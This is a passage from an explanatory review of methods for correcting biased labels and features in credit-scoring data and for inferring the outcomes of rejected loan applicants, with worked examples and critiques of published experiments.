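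They also tried the German Credit data, splitting people into two groups at age 30. The measured violation of demographic parity fell from 0.077 to 0.014, while the error rate rose from 24.85% to 25.15%. The published error rates are consistent with a test set of 330 people, in which case the increase would be one extra mistake. With a test set that small, chance could also explain much of the fall in the violation.

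### Holding one group to the other's standard

Sengamedu and Pham's *FAIRLABEL* is designed to find individual refusals that a lender would not have made if the applicant had been in the favoured group. It trains a model on the favoured group alone and applies it to the disfavoured group. Where the record shows a refusal but the model predicts an approval, the method changes the label to an approval. An optional second stage uses a model trained on the disfavoured group to change some of the favoured group's approvals to refusals.

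Used alone, the first stage assumes that the favoured group's labels are correct. In the lending example, if the two groups have similar features, it should move the disfavoured group towards 60% without demoting anyone. This would be correct if the lender had only penalised the disfavoured group. If the lender had also been too lenient with the favoured group, the method would extend that leniency to the disfavoured group as well. The first stage also assumes that features mean the same thing in both groups, which is doubtful if one group has thinner credit files.

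Sengamedu and Pham tested FairLabel on 100,000 artificial cases at a time, changing some labels to create bias so that they knew which were wrong. With bias injected at a rate of 20%, FairLabel had a correct flip rate of 86.7%. The rate for a model trained on both groups was 71.9%, presumably because it had learned some of the bias it was supposed to detect. FairLabel did worse on another measure, at 20.0% against 11.5%. Sengamedu and Pham define this measure as the share of wrong labels missed but discuss it as the share of labels changed by mistake. If the second meaning is right, FairLabel finds more of the bias partly by approving more people in general. In the test described most fully, group membership was random and unrelated to merit, so the favoured group's standard was right for everyone by design.

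On real data, nobody knows which labels are wrong, so the paper reports the disparate impact ratio of models trained on the corrected labels. The ratio rose from 0.31 to 0.67 in the census data, from 0.90 to 1.03 in German Credit, and from 0.62 to 1.16 in Compas, a US dataset on reoffending. A ratio of 1.16 means the group that used to get favourable predictions less often now gets them 16% more often than the other group. Sengamedu and Pham suggest tuning the method to bring the ratio close to 1, but this would again use equal rates to judge whether the labels are right.

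### Deleting suspect cases

A lender that suspects a label but can't tell what it should have been can delete the case. Verma and colleagues prefer this to relabelling because the problem may be in how people entered the data rather than in the decision. Their method generates artificial pairs of applicants who differ only in the protected attribute, 100 pairs for every case in the data. When a pair gets different predictions from the model, the method assumes that the less confident prediction is the unfair one. Influence functions then estimate which training cases contributed most to the unfair predictions. The method deletes the top-ranked cases, 1% of the data at a time, until the share of pairs with different predictions stops falling.

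The ranking can be wrong, even in the invented file of seven loan decisions mentioned earlier. The biased refusal correctly came first, but the approval of a Black applicant with a high income came second, although it was consistent with how the lender treated white applicants. The stopping rule kept this correct label in the data. Deleting both cases would have raised the share of pairs with different predictions from 0.14% to 16%.

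On two credit datasets, with sex as the protected attribute, the method gave mixed results. The figures are for the network with the fewest differing pairs:

| Data and method | Pairs with different predictions | Accuracy | Gap between men and women |
|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit, no correction | 6.2% | 75% | 1.6 points |
| German Credit, sex left out | 0% | 82% | 3.1 points |
| German Credit, cases deleted | 0% | 81% | 9.8 points |
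| Card defaults, no correction | 1.2% | 76% | 12 points |
| Card defaults, sex left out | 0% | 78% | 6.1 points |
| Card defaults, cases deleted | 0% | 80% | 0.12 points |

Leaving sex out of the data guarantees a score of 0% on the pairs test, because the model then receives identical data for both applicants. On German Credit, it also gave slightly better accuracy and a much smaller gap than deleting cases. In a harder test, the paired applicants could also differ slightly in numerical features such as income. Deleting cases then did a little better than leaving sex out on German Credit (1.6% of pairs against 1.9%) and clearly better on card defaults (0% against 1.6%).

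The accuracy figures probably overstate how well the method works. Verma and colleagues also removed suspect cases from the test data, because they wanted to measure accuracy only on fair decisions. But they used the same method to choose those cases, and a model looks more accurate once the cases that don't fit its pattern are gone.

The method also assumes that the labels record someone's decisions. A card default is an event rather than a decision, so deleting it as suspect removes a real loss from the data. The automated cleaning tool in *Beyond Aggregate Calibration* would have done this.

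DualFair, designed for mortgages, combines deletion with resampling (Singh, Singh and colleagues, 2022, *Developing a Novel Fair-Loan Classifier through a Multi-Sensitive Debiasing Pipeline*). It divides US mortgage applications into 27 subgroups by race, sex and ethnicity, with a "joint" category in each attribute for couples who differ on it. It then drops some cases and creates artificial ones until every subgroup has the same approval rate. Finally, it trains a model, tries every combination of race, sex and ethnicity for each applicant, and deletes the case if the prediction changes.

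This procedure doesn't test whether a label is right. It removes a correct approval if the model's prediction for that applicant depends on race, and it keeps a wrong refusal if the model would refuse the applicant whichever race is entered. The artificial cases also resemble existing ones and carry the same labels, so they can add more wrong refusals before the check begins.

Singh and colleagues trained logistic regressions to predict lenders' decisions, using a national sample of 2,265,000 records and separate data from six states. In the national data, the share of test cases whose prediction changed with race, sex or ethnicity fell from 1.7% to 0.4%. The share also fell in four states but rose in Illinois, from 0.6% to 1.1%, and in Washington, from 1.8% to 2.6%. National accuracy fell from 98% to 97%, and the share of approved applicants whom the model would have refused rose from 2%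 to 5%.

These results are weak evidence of how the model would treat new applicants, because Singh and colleagues also ran the test data through DualFair. That step deletes cases whose predictions change with race, sex or ethnicity, which are almost exactly the cases their main measure counts.

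## How do methods repair the features?

Some pre-processing methods change applicants' recorded incomes, debts and other features instead of correcting the labels. This can help even when the bias comes from past decisions or from the sample, because a model scores people from their features. If those features don't indicate who belongs to the disfavoured group, the model can't repeat a lender's unequal treatment by giving that group lower scores.

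If x̃ stands for the repaired features, the goal is

P(x̃ | favoured) = P(x̃ | disfavoured)

Any model that uses only x̃ then gives both groups the same distribution of scores, so a lender applying any single cut-off approves the same share of each. *Efficient fair PCA for fair representation learning* (2023) describes this as the reasoning behind a family of methods.

Deleting the features that reveal the group is simpler but less reliable. In a simulation from *Repairing without Retraining* (2019), two features each revealed the group, and the outcome depended on their combination. Deleting one feature and retraining the model raised the measured disparity from 14.0% to 24.8%.

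### Disparate impact and guessing the group

Feldman, Friedler and colleagues (2014), in *Certifying and removing disparate impact*, imagine an auditor who can see a lender's data but not its model. If the model approves two groups at very different rates, its approvals contain some information about which group each applicant belongs to. So if nobody can guess the group from the features, no model that uses only those features can have a large disparate impact.

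The balanced error rate (BER) measures how accurately an auditor can guess which group each applicant belongs to. It is the average of the error rates in the two groups, and random guessing gives 0.5. In the example with 1,000 applicants, suppose the auditor guesses that everyone approved is in the favoured group and everyone rejected is in the disfavoured group. The guess is wrong for 40% of the favoured group and 30% of the disfavoured group, so the BER is 0.35.

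The 80% rule translates into a BER threshold. Let β be the disfavoured group's approval rate. If the disparate impact ratio is exactly 0.8, the favoured group's rate is 1.25β, the gap is 0.25β, and the same guess has an error of

BER = 1/2 − β/8

To certify the data, the auditor trains the best possible model for predicting the group from the features. If even that model's BER is above the threshold, no credit model that approves at least a share β of the disfavoured group can have a ratio of 0.8 or less.

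The threshold is 0.4625 with a β of 30% and 0.494 with a β of 5%. The latter is hard to distinguish from random guessing, so the test has little power for lenders that approve few people. The certificate also depends on the quality of the auditor's model, because a weak one may miss patterns that a credit model could use. Data that fail the test could lead to disparate impact with some model, though not necessarily with the lender's.

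### The disparate impact remover

For data that fail, Feldman and colleagues propose a repair now known as the disparate impact remover:

1. Take one feature, such as income, and rank everyone within their own group.
2. For each rank, find the income at that rank in each group.
3. Take the median of those incomes, which for two groups is the midpoint.
4. Give that income to everyone at that rank, whichever group they belong to.
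5. Repeat for every other feature, and leave the labels as they are.

A lender can also move each value only part of the way:

repaired value = (1 − λ) × original value + λ × common value

Here λ runs from 0 (no repair) to 1 (full repair). Suppose someone in the favoured group earns $80,000 and someone at the same rank in the disfavoured group earns $60,000:

| | Favoured group | Disfavoured group |
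|---|---|---|
| Original income | $80,000 | $60,000 |
| Half repair (λ = 0.5) | $75,000 | $65,000 |
| Full repair (λ = 1) | $70,000 | $70,000 |

Feldman and colleagues choose the median because it makes the groups alike with the least total change. But with two groups, any common income between $60,000 and $80,000 requires the same total change of $20,000, so the midpoint is a convention, like the 45% approval rate in massaging.

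The repair also doesn't settle which approval rate is right. Suppose income was the only feature in the example with 1,000 applicants, and the lender approved the top 60% of earners in the favoured group and the top 30% in the disfavoured group. After full repair, people at the same rank look identical:

| Income rank within group | Favoured group | Disfavoured group | Approval rate the model learns |
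|---|---|---|---|
| Top 30% | 150 approved | 150 approved | 100% |
| Next 30% | 150 approved | 150 rejected | 50% |
| Bottom 40% | 200 rejected | 200 rejected | 0% |

Both groups have an approval rate of 60% if the lender approves the middle band and 30% if it doesn't. The repair is the same whether the lender produced these records by holding the disfavoured group to a higher standard or by applying one income threshold to everyone when that group earned less.

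### What the remover keeps and what it loses

Full repair preserves the order of people within each group, so a model can still favour the highest earners in each. But it also removes the difference between the groups, including any part that affects repayment. Suppose a lender caps debt payments at 40% of income. Someone who earns $60,000 could pay up to $2,000 a month. With a repaired income of $70,000, the cap rises to about $2,333, which is 47% of their actual income. The repair makes more sense for a feature that past bias has distorted than for one that measures the money available for payments.

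*A proposal of smooth interpolation to optimal transport for restoring biased data* (2025) cites a limit on how much a closely related repair can reduce accuracy. The repair raises the error of the best possible model by at most a constant times a measure of how far apart the groups' features were originally, so it reduces accuracy only slightly when the groups barely differ.

Selection bias can distort the ranks. If the lender in the table ranks only its borrowers, the median borrower in the disfavoured group is at the 85th percentile of that group's applicants, and the median borrower in the favoured group is at the 70th percentile of theirs. The repair would give both the same income, although the first ranks higher among their own group's applicants. A lender can avoid this by ranking all applicants, since it usually has the features of those it rejected.

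The repair also loses detail when one group is small. In the experiments by Feldman and colleagues, the number of distinct ranks equaled the number of people in the smallest group. If one group had 20 people and another had 500, about 25 people in the larger group would share each repaired value. The method also can't rank categories with no natural order, such as occupation, so Feldman and colleagues dropped those features. *BiMi Sheets* reports that the version in the AIF360 software toolkit handles only two groups, but it also mistakenly describes the method as changing labels.

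The lender also has to repair each new applicant's features, so it must know the applicant's group when it makes the decision, which reweighing and massaging do not require. A repair may also work less well on people whose data was not used to fit it. *Optimal Transport for Fairness* (2024) learned a newer kind of repair from a small sample of the census income data and applied it to the remaining records. Among people with similar education, the link between gender and the features (age and weekly working hours) fell about fourfold in the sample but only threefold in the rest.

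### Patterns across several features

Because the remover repairs each feature separately, combinations of features can still reveal the group. Suppose half of each group has a high income and half has low debt, but 40% of the favoured group has both and only 25% of the disfavoured group does. Neither income nor debt alone predicts the group, so the remover changes nothing. A model that approves only people with high income and low debt will still approve 40% of one group and 25% of the other, a disparate impact ratio of 0.625.

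Feldman and colleagues prove that fully repairing a single feature hides the applicant's group, and this example shows why the proof does not extend to several features. *An algorithm for removing sensitive information* (2017) deals with this by repairing features in a chain. A lender might repair income first, then repair debt among people with the same repaired income, and so on. Each step divides the applicants more finely, so a long chain needs a lot of data.

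### Is partial repair a sensible compromise?

The main argument for partial repair is that it lets the user choose the trade-off between equality and accuracy. Feldman and colleagues tried eleven levels of repair on three datasets. All three failed the 80% rule before repair, and repair could bring each of them above the threshold. Full repair lowered balanced accuracy (1 − BER) only from 74% to 72% on the census data, but on German Credit it left the model no better than guessing.

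This helps a lender that has to weigh one goal against the other. But λ controls how far the features move, and the lender can only find out by trial how that affects approval rates. With some partly repaired datasets in the experiments, the group that originally had the lower approval rate ended up with the higher one.

The accuracy side of the trade-off is also uncertain. Feldman and colleagues point out that losing accuracy may be desirable when it is measured against biased labels. Half repair would be right if a lender had evidence that half of the gap in a feature came from bias. Without such evidence, choosing λ to reach a ratio of 0.8 satisfies the rule but doesn't show that the repaired features are closer to the truth.

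### Optimised pre-processing

The disparate impact remover follows a fixed recipe. Calmon, Wei and colleagues, in *Optimized Pre-Processing for Discrimination Prevention* (2017), instead let the user state limits and have an algorithm search for the smallest change that meets them. The result is a random mapping, which gives the chance that a person with features x and label y will receive new features x̂ and a new label ŷ:

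P(x̂, ŷ | x, y, group)

For example, the record of a rejected applicant in the disfavoured group might have an 80% chance of staying the same, a 15% chance of being changed to an approval, and a 5% chance of being moved up an income bracket. The algorithm sets these probabilities to keep the overall mix of features and labels as close as possible to the original, subject to two limits.

The first limit is on discrimination. For each label and every pair of groups,

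|P(ŷ | group 1) / P(ŷ | group 2) − 1| ≤ ε

With approval rates of 60% and 30%, this quantity is 1. An ε of 0.1 would allow rates of 47% and 43%.

The second limit is on how much the mapping may distort any one person's record. The user puts a cost on each kind of change and sets a budget c for the expected cost:

E[cost of changing (x, y) to (x̂, ŷ) | x, y, group] ≤ c

Suppose moving up one income bracket counts as a change of 1, and turning a rejection into an approval counts as a change of 2. If the limit on the expected change is 0.4, a rejected applicant could have at most a 40% chance of the first change or a 20% chance of the second. Without this limit, the algorithm could meet all its other requirements perfectly by replacing each person's record with one drawn at random from the whole population. Some combinations of limits are also impossible to meet. On the Compas reoffending data,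 with the expected change limited to 0.25, Calmon and colleagues found no mapping that brought ε below about 0.2.

An earlier version of the paper shows what the mapping did to those data with a looser budget of 0.5 and an ε of 0.1:

| Group | Recorded reoffending before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Black men | 59.3% | 40.4% |
| White men | 43.0% | 40.4% |
| Black women | 39.3% | 39.3% |
| White women | 36.7% | 36.7% |

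Calmon and colleagues heavily penalised adding reoffences that had not happened, so the algorithm closed the gap mostly by erasing real ones. It also moved some people under 25 into the 25–45 age category. As a side effect, recorded reoffending rose among White men in that category with one to three earlier offences.

If the labels recorded repayment, an algorithm with similar penalties for changing the data would erase defaults. The default rates in the lending example are 15% and 10%, so an algorithm that changed only labels would have to turn 12 of the favoured group's 45 defaults into repayments to meet an ε of 0.1. A model trained on the result would underestimate the lender's losses.

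Unlike the remover, this method works on whole combinations of features, so it can account for joint patterns. But it needs a probability for every combination, and ten features with five categories each have nearly 10 million combinations. Calmon and colleagues used two or three features in their experiments, and Moldovan had to cut a credit dataset to five features because the algorithm was so slow (*Algorithmic decision making methods for fair credit scoring*, 2022). Sorting income and debt into a few broad categories also discards predictive information before the mapping begins.

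The limit on discrimination applies to the new labels, so the new features may still reveal the group. The limit also holds for a model's predictions if the model fits the new data well and can use the protected attribute. If the model can't use that attribute, extending the limit to its predictions requires an extra condition that makes the best mapping much harder to find.

### Learned fair representations

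Zemel, Wu and colleagues (2013), in *Learning Fair Representations*, replace the original features altogether. Their method creates a small set of prototypes, which are invented applicants with their own incomes, debts and so on. It then describes each real applicant by how closely he or she resembles each prototype. If d_k is the applicant's distance from prototype k, that prototype's share is

M_k = exp(−d_k) / Σ_j exp(−d_j)

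With two prototypes at distances of 1 and 2, the shares are 73% and 27%. If the prototypes have approval scores of 0.9 and 0.4, the applicant's score is 0.73 × 0.9 + 0.27 × 0.4, or about 0.77.

The algorithm chooses the prototypes and their scores to minimise a loss with three parts:

L = A_z L_z + A_x L_x + A_y L_y

- L_z compares the two groups' average shares of each prototype and adds up the differences.
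- L_x measures how badly the prototypes reconstruct each applicant's original features.
- L_y measures how badly the scores predict the recorded labels.

The user sets the weights A_z, A_x and A_y. A larger A_z hides the group better, but usually makes the representation worse at rebuilding the features and predicting the label. The representation keeps information that helps with either task, so one trained on biased approvals may still help a model to imitate the lender's choices within each group. A later paper, *Learning Fair Representations via an Adversarial Framework* (2019), criticises the prototypes for being inflexible and losing too much information.

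Zemel and colleagues envisage an impartial party building the representation and companies then training whatever models they like on it. To test this, they built a representation of the census data for predicting income, then used it to predict age. Accuracy was less than 7% lower than with a model trained on the original features, and the gap between men and women was more than 97% smaller.

Prototypes combine all of a person's features, so they can hide joint patterns that the disparate impact remover would miss. But L_z compares only each group's average share of each prototype. Suppose there are two prototypes, with scores of 0.2 and 0.8. Everyone in one group has a 50% share of each, while half of the other group matches the first prototype almost perfectly and half matches the second. The average shares are equal, so L_z is practically zero, and both groups have an average score of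 0.5. A cut-off of 0.6 still approves nobody in the first group and half of the second.

Zemel and colleagues checked whether a model could predict the group from the prototype shares, and its accuracy moved much closer to 50%. However, they used a simple linear model, and a more flexible one might have predicted the group more accurately. *The Frontiers of Fairness in Machine Learning* (2018), a survey of the field, warns that the benefits depend critically on how thoroughly a method removes links with the protected attribute, which makes it hard for auditors and regulators to certify the result.

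### Explaining a refusal with altered features

US lenders must give the principal reasons when they refuse credit. *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (2019) lists examples from the regulation's sample form, such as "income insufficient for amount of credit requested". Lenders do not have to describe how each factor affected the decision, but the reasons must "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored", according to the official commentary quoted in *Five policy uses of algorithmic transparency and explainability* (2023). A 2026 rule change kept the duty to give reasons, according to *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026).

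Repaired features make these reasons harder to state truthfully. Suppose incomes differ by $20,000 at every rank and a model requires a repaired income of at least $72,000. Someone in the favoured group who earns $80,000 has a repaired income of $70,000 and is refused. Someone in the disfavoured group who earns $65,000 has a repaired income of $75,000 and qualifies. Giving the first applicant "insufficient income" as the reason would be misleading, because the lender accepted someone with a lower income. The full explanation is that the applicant's income was too low for a member of the favoured group.

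With full repair, the lender can at least convert the requirement back into actual income. The first applicant would need $82,000, while a member of the disfavoured group would need $62,000. If several features were repaired, the lender could convert the requirement for each one, but it would have to set different targets for different groups on debt as well as income.

Optimised pre-processing makes decisions even harder to explain honestly, because it also changes new applicants' features at random. A person might be refused because the mapping happened to put them in a lower income bracket, and might be approved if they applied again with the same documents. Two applicants from the same group with identical records could also get different decisions.

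Learned representations describe each applicant by a set of prototype shares, so the lender has no altered income or debt to cite when explaining a decision. The lender could work out which real features moved an applicant towards low-scoring prototypes, but only with a further calculation. Zemel and colleagues also let the distance formula weight features differently in each group, so the same change in debt could affect two applicants differently. This helps when a feature predicts repayment better in one group than in the other, but even an accurate explanation may then depend on the applicant's group.

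## How do lenders estimate the missing outcomes of rejected applicants?

Even after repairing applicants' features, a lender does not know whether those it rejected would have repaid. In the example with 1,000 applicants, the lender has repayment labels for 450 people and only application forms for the other 550, of whom 410 would have repaid. Reject inference tries to use those forms. Most versions are pre-processing, because they add guessed labels to the training data or give accepted borrowers different weights. Others change the model so that it describes the lender's approval decisions as well as repayment.

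### When accepted borrowers are enough

A lender doesn't always need reject inference. If outcomes are missing at random, people with the same recorded features x default equally often whether or not the lender approved them:

P(default | x, approved) = P(default | x)

Logistic regression estimates only this probability, not how common each kind of applicant is. A shortage of low-income borrowers therefore makes its estimates for low incomes less precise but doesn't bias them. *Reject Inference Methods in Credit Scoring* (Ehrhardt, Biernacki and colleagues, 2021) shows that, with enough data, a logistic regression trained on accepted borrowers has nearly the same coefficients as one trained on all applicants. This holds only if the model is correctly specified, meaning that some set of coefficients gives the true probabilities.

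Even when outcomes are missing at random, a model with the wrong shape can badly misjudge the risk of rejected applicants. Suppose the default risk is 5% for people who spend 10% of their income on debt, 8% for those who spend 20%, 18% for those who spend 30% and 50% for those who spend 40%. Logistic regression fits a straight line to the log-odds of default, but the log-odds of these four risks curve upwards. A lender that approves only people who spend 20% or less will fit the line to the first two groups, and predict risks of 13% and 19% for the other two instead of 18% and 50%. The outcomes in this example are missing at random because approval depends only on a recorded feature.

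Ehrhardt and colleagues add that decision trees and some other methods lack this protection even when outcomes are missing at random, because the mix of people in the training data also influences them.

### Weighting accepted borrowers to resemble all applicants

Importance weighting gives more influence to accepted borrowers who resemble rejected applicants. Each borrower's weight is

w(x) = P(approved) / P(approved | x)

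If the lender approves 45% of all applicants, a borrower whose features gave a 90% chance of approval gets a weight of 0.5, and one whose features gave a 15% chance gets a weight of 3. Banks often estimate the chance of approval by sorting applicants into about ten score bands and counting the share approved in each. Reweighing, by contrast, calculates weights from group and label.

Reweighting assumes that outcomes are missing at random and that every kind of applicant has some chance of approval. Under those assumptions, it could help the lender whose model has the wrong shape. If that lender had approved a few people with heavy debts, the weights would count them in proportion to their share of applicants, and the fitted line would be the best straight line for all applicants. But if the lender has no such borrowers on file, there is nobody to weight. Ehrhardt and colleagues give the example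 of jobless applicants, whom lenders never finance.

Weights based on recorded features cannot correct for facts the lender did not record. In the earlier court-judgment example, all 80 borrowers have the same recorded features and get the same weight, so the estimated repayment rate stays at 87.5% when the true rate is 80%. Banasik and Crook (2005), in *Reject Inference, Augmentation, and Sample Selection*, describe this problem as omitted variable bias. The missing variable is related to both approval and repayment, and the model attributes its effect to the recorded features.

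Large weights also reduce how much information a sample provides. Bücker (2026), in *The price of a weak shadow variable*, reanalysed 9,780 applications to a German bank, which accepted 4,000. The bank approved 63.4% of existing customers but 6.5% of new ones, and one accepted borrower needed a weight of 307. After weighting, the 4,000 borrowers provided about as much information as 342 equally weighted ones. Leaving out new customers would raise that figure to about 1,950, but they are the people the bank most needs to learn about.

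### Filling in the missing labels

The simplest method is to label every rejected applicant bad, which assumes that none of them would have repaid. In the example, this labels 140 people correctly and 410 incorrectly. The file's repayment rate falls from 87% to 39%, although the true rate is 80%. The repayment labels now nearly match the lender's approval decisions.

Cut-off labelling uses a model trained on accepted borrowers to score the rejected applicants. It labels those whose predicted risk is above a chosen threshold as bad and the rest as good. This assumes that the pattern the model learned also holds for rejected applicants, and it treats a probability as a certainty. If 100 rejected applicants each have a predicted risk of 30% and the threshold is 50%, all 100 are labelled good, although the predictions imply that about 30 of them would default. Ehrhardt and colleagues show that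 the retrained model's predictions are too close to 0% or 100%, and that more data does not remove the error.

Fuzzy augmentation avoids this by entering each of those people as 0.7 of a good case and 0.3 of a bad one. For logistic regression, however, Ehrhardt and colleagues prove that the retrained model has the same coefficients as before, because the added cases exactly match the predictions it was already making.

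Parcelling assumes that rejected applicants are riskier than accepted borrowers with similar scores. The lender sorts all applicants into score bands, multiplies the default rate among accepted borrowers in each band by a "prudence factor", and labels the resulting share of the band's rejected applicants as bad. Ehrhardt and colleagues describe a factor of 1.15 as common in-house practice. With that factor, if 20% of a band's accepted borrowers default, the lender labels 23% of its rejected applicants as bad.

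Parcelling can therefore work when outcomes are missing not at random, but only if the lender chooses the right factor, which it cannot work out from its own data. If all 1,000 applicants in the example fell into one band, a factor of 1.15 would label 84 rejected applicants bad, but 140 would have defaulted, so the right factor would be 1.91. Ehrhardt and colleagues also point out that applicants without a loan include some whom the lender approved but who found a better offer elsewhere, and who may be no riskier than its borrowers.

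Credit bureau records can replace some guesses about rejected applicants with evidence, because a person refused by one lender may have borrowed from another. Blattner and Nelson judged refused mortgage applicants by how they repaid other debts. The lender has to assume that people who repaid another lender's loan would also have repaid its own, which is doubtful if the amounts or interest rates were very different. It learns nothing about people whom every lender refused. A weaker version of this method labels rejected applicants by their bureau score, which is a prediction rather than an outcome.

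### Modelling the approval decision

Selection models, which go back to work by the economist James Heckman in the 1970s, use two linked equations:

approved if a(x) + u > 0

defaults if b(x) + v > 0

Here a(x) and b(x) are the effects of the recorded features on approval and default, and u and v are the effects of everything unrecorded. If staff refuse people with unrecorded court judgments, people with high v tend to have low u. The model estimates this correlation and uses it to correct its predictions of default. A correlation of zero means outcomes are missing at random.

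This approach changes the model rather than the data, so it isn't pre-processing. The usual version for yes-or-no outcomes, the bivariate probit, assumes that u and v follow normal distributions. It tends to be unreliable unless some feature affects approval but not default, and such features are hard to find in lending.

In simulations by Kozodoi and colleagues, a Heckman model predicted very poorly when the lender followed its scorecard. An accurate scorecard ties approval so closely to expected repayment that the model's equations for approval and repayment are hard to separate. The model predicted better than their own method only when staff overrode more than 20% to 25% of the scorecard's decisions, which may happen at some traditional banks but is unlikely at a highly automated lender.

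### Self-learning

Self-learning starts like cut-off labelling but adds only the rejected applicants whose labels seem clearest. It then retrains the model and repeats the process. Any early mistakes can spread, because the model learns from its own guesses. Kozodoi and colleagues designed a more cautious version called bias-aware self-learning:

1. Set aside the rejected applicants who differ most from accepted borrowers, and those who resemble them most.
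2. Train a logistic regression on the accepted borrowers and use it to score a random sample of the remaining rejected applicants.
3. Label only those with the highest and lowest scores, adding more bad cases than good ones.
4. Train a gradient boosting model on the enlarged data.
5. Repeat from step 2 until the estimated performance on all applicants stops improving.

Predictions about the most unusual applicants are unreliable, and the most familiar ones would add little information. The method uses logistic regression to label rejected applicants because it is less likely to overfit and, unlike decision trees, can extend a trend beyond the range of the accepted borrowers. The method still assumes that the trend continues among the applicants it labels.

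Kozodoi and colleagues corrected only part of the selection bias, by labelling a small, carefully chosen set of rejected applicants. They found that this improved predictions, whereas correcting the sample fully added so many wrong labels that predictions got worse.

Ribeiro and Raimundo (2025), in *Balancing Performance and Reject Inclusion*, take a similar approach, but label the rejected applicants closest to the accepted ones.

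### A test on randomly approved loans

Most researchers can't check whether reject inference worked, because nobody knows whether the rejected applicants would have repaid. Kozodoi and colleagues could check because Monedo, an online lender making small loans in Spain, had approved 1,967 applications at random, including some it would normally have refused. The training data covered 39,579 accepted applications and 18,047 rejected ones, with 2,409 features for each. A loan counted as bad if the borrower was behind on payments for at least three months in a row. Of the loans approved in the usual way, 39% were bad, compared with 66% of those approved at random.

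Accepted applications make up 69% of the training data, but Monedo can't have accepted 69% of its real applicants. If it had, more than 100% of those it rejected would have had to be bad risks for the overall share of bad risks to reach 66%. Kozodoi and colleagues mention historical approval rates of 20% to 40%, which would imply that roughly 73% to 84% of rejected applicants were bad risks.

The comparison covered ten approaches. One was an autoencoder, a neural network that transforms the features so that accepted borrowers look more like all applicants. The last column shows the average share of bad loans if the lender approved the 20% to 40% of applicants that each model ranked safest.

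| Method | What it changes | AUC | Bad loans among those approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore rejected applicants | Nothing | 0.798 | 23.9% |
| Label all rejected applicants bad | Labels | 0.668 | 31.4% |
| Autoencoder | Features | 0.730 | 30.6% |
| Bivariate probit | Model | 0.744 | 30.2% |
| Labels from bureau scores | Labels | 0.798 | 25.1% |
| Cut-off labelling | Labels | 0.803 | 24.6% |
| Two-step Heckman model | Model | 0.803 | 23.8% |
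| Parcelling | Labels | 0.804 | 24.0% |
| Importance weighting | Weights | 0.804 | 23.5% |
| Bias-aware self-learning | Labels | 0.817 | 22.1% |

Labelling every rejected applicant bad did the most damage, even though most of those labels were probably right. Because the wrong labels were not randomly distributed, the model learned to reject the kinds of people Monedo had rejected before, including those who would have repaid.

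Some of the standard methods helped, but only slightly. Bias-aware self-learning clearly did best, but it would have prevented only about two bad loans in every hundred approved. Kozodoi and colleagues conclude that reject inference has "modest potential". The result comes from one unusually risky portfolio, and in their simulations the gains from self-learning disappeared once the lender accepted more than about 20% of applicants. That limit depended on the simulated population, in which only 30% of people were good risks.

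### Why testing only on borrowers is misleading

Kozodoi and colleagues found a larger problem with testing models only on accepted borrowers, which made the models look better than they were. The typical error in AUC was 0.123, so a model with a true AUC of 0.80 would appear to have about 0.92. Importance weighting did not help, with an error of 0.128.

Bayesian evaluation instead includes the rejected applicants in the test. It takes each one's default risk from an existing scorecard and uses that risk to draw a random label, so someone with a risk of 70% is labelled bad in about 70% of the draws. It then calculates the AUC for each complete set of labels and averages the results. With this method, the typical error fell to 0.011.

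Ehrhardt and colleagues warn that performance figures based on inferred outcomes are misleading. That objection is answered for Monedo, because the estimates were close to the results from its random loans. A lender without such loans would have to trust that its old scorecard was a good enough guide. In simulations by Kozodoi and colleagues, Bayesian evaluation still outperformed testing on borrowers alone when a lot of noise was added to the old scores, but it became less accurate when staff based decisions on unrecorded facts.

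Kozodoi and colleagues also estimated how much profit each improvement would add on a typical $375 loan, assuming that the lender loses half of what a defaulter owes. Self-learning added $2.97, and using Bayesian evaluation to choose the approval rate added $29.27. The larger figure conflicts with another of their results, a maximum gain of 5.67 cents per dollar lent, or about $21 per loan. Even at $21, improving evaluation would add several times as much profit as improving training with self-learning.

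*Shallow Self-Learning for Reject Inference in Credit Scoring* (2019) found that choosing between models by their results on accepted borrowers can lead to a worse one. It proposed a "kickout" measure, which rewards a corrected model for dropping known defaulters from the people it would approve. *Balancing Performance and Inclusion*, which tests Ribeiro and Raimundo's method, reports a trade-off between AUC and a kickout-based measure, so a lender may have to choose between them.

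### Tests that found no reliable winner

Ehrhardt and colleagues were more sceptical after testing the methods on three portfolios from the French lender Crédit Agricole, with about 200,000, 30,000 and 30,000 loans. They raised the approval cut-off, treated everyone below it as rejected, and checked each method against those people's real outcomes. No method did consistently better than a logistic regression fitted to the remaining borrowers.

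In the simulations, importance weighting and parcelling did worse than ignoring rejected applicants when the cut-off was high, even if logistic regression had the wrong form for the data. Weighting could not help there because no accepted applicants had low scores. A model of how features are distributed among good and bad applicants, which can learn from unlabelled applications, did best. But the simulated data had been generated from exactly that kind of distribution. On the real loans, this type of model did worse than logistic regression when few people were "rejected", and looked promising only when many were.

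These tests could not show whether reject inference helps when staff use unrecorded information. The pretend rejections followed a score built from recorded features, so outcomes were close to missing at random by design. Everyone in the data had also passed the bank's real screening, whereas Monedo's tougher test included people the lender would have refused. Monedo also used gradient boosting on thousands of features, while Crédit Agricole used logistic regression on a few categories, where correction is less likely to matter.

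### What the German bank's data could not reveal

When outcomes are missing not at random, a lender needs to learn how its staff's hidden information affected approvals. It can do this with a shadow variable, which is a feature that predicts repayment but has no effect on approval among people with the same outcome and other features.

Suppose 60% of good borrowers and 90% of bad borrowers rent their homes, and the lender ignores renting when it makes decisions. If 75% of rejected applicants rent, about half of all rejected applicants must be bad risks, because an equal mix of 60% and 90% gives 75%. But if the figures for good and bad borrowers were 60% and 61%, a one-point error in any of these percentages could change the estimate from no bad risks to all bad risks.

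The German bank's data had this second problem. Only 169 of its 4,000 borrowers defaulted. A 2013 study that Bücker co-authored used months at the current address as the shadow variable because it seemed to have no effect on approval. Bücker's reanalysis shows that the variable hardly predicted repayment either, scoring 0.33 on a test where 10 is the usual minimum.

The 2013 model estimated that good applicants' odds of approval were 939 times those of bad applicants with the same recorded features. Bücker finds that the data are compatible with any ratio from 1.6 to about 630,000. This range is approximate, since Bücker does not claim exactly 95% coverage for the method used to calculate it. The data therefore don't determine how large a correction the bank should make.

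None of the bank's 13 features would have done better. Four had no detectable effect on approval but predicted repayment too weakly. The credit bureau score was the only strong predictor, but it was among the features that most affected approval. Bücker also found no usable shadow variable in 1.8 million LendingClub applications from 2014.

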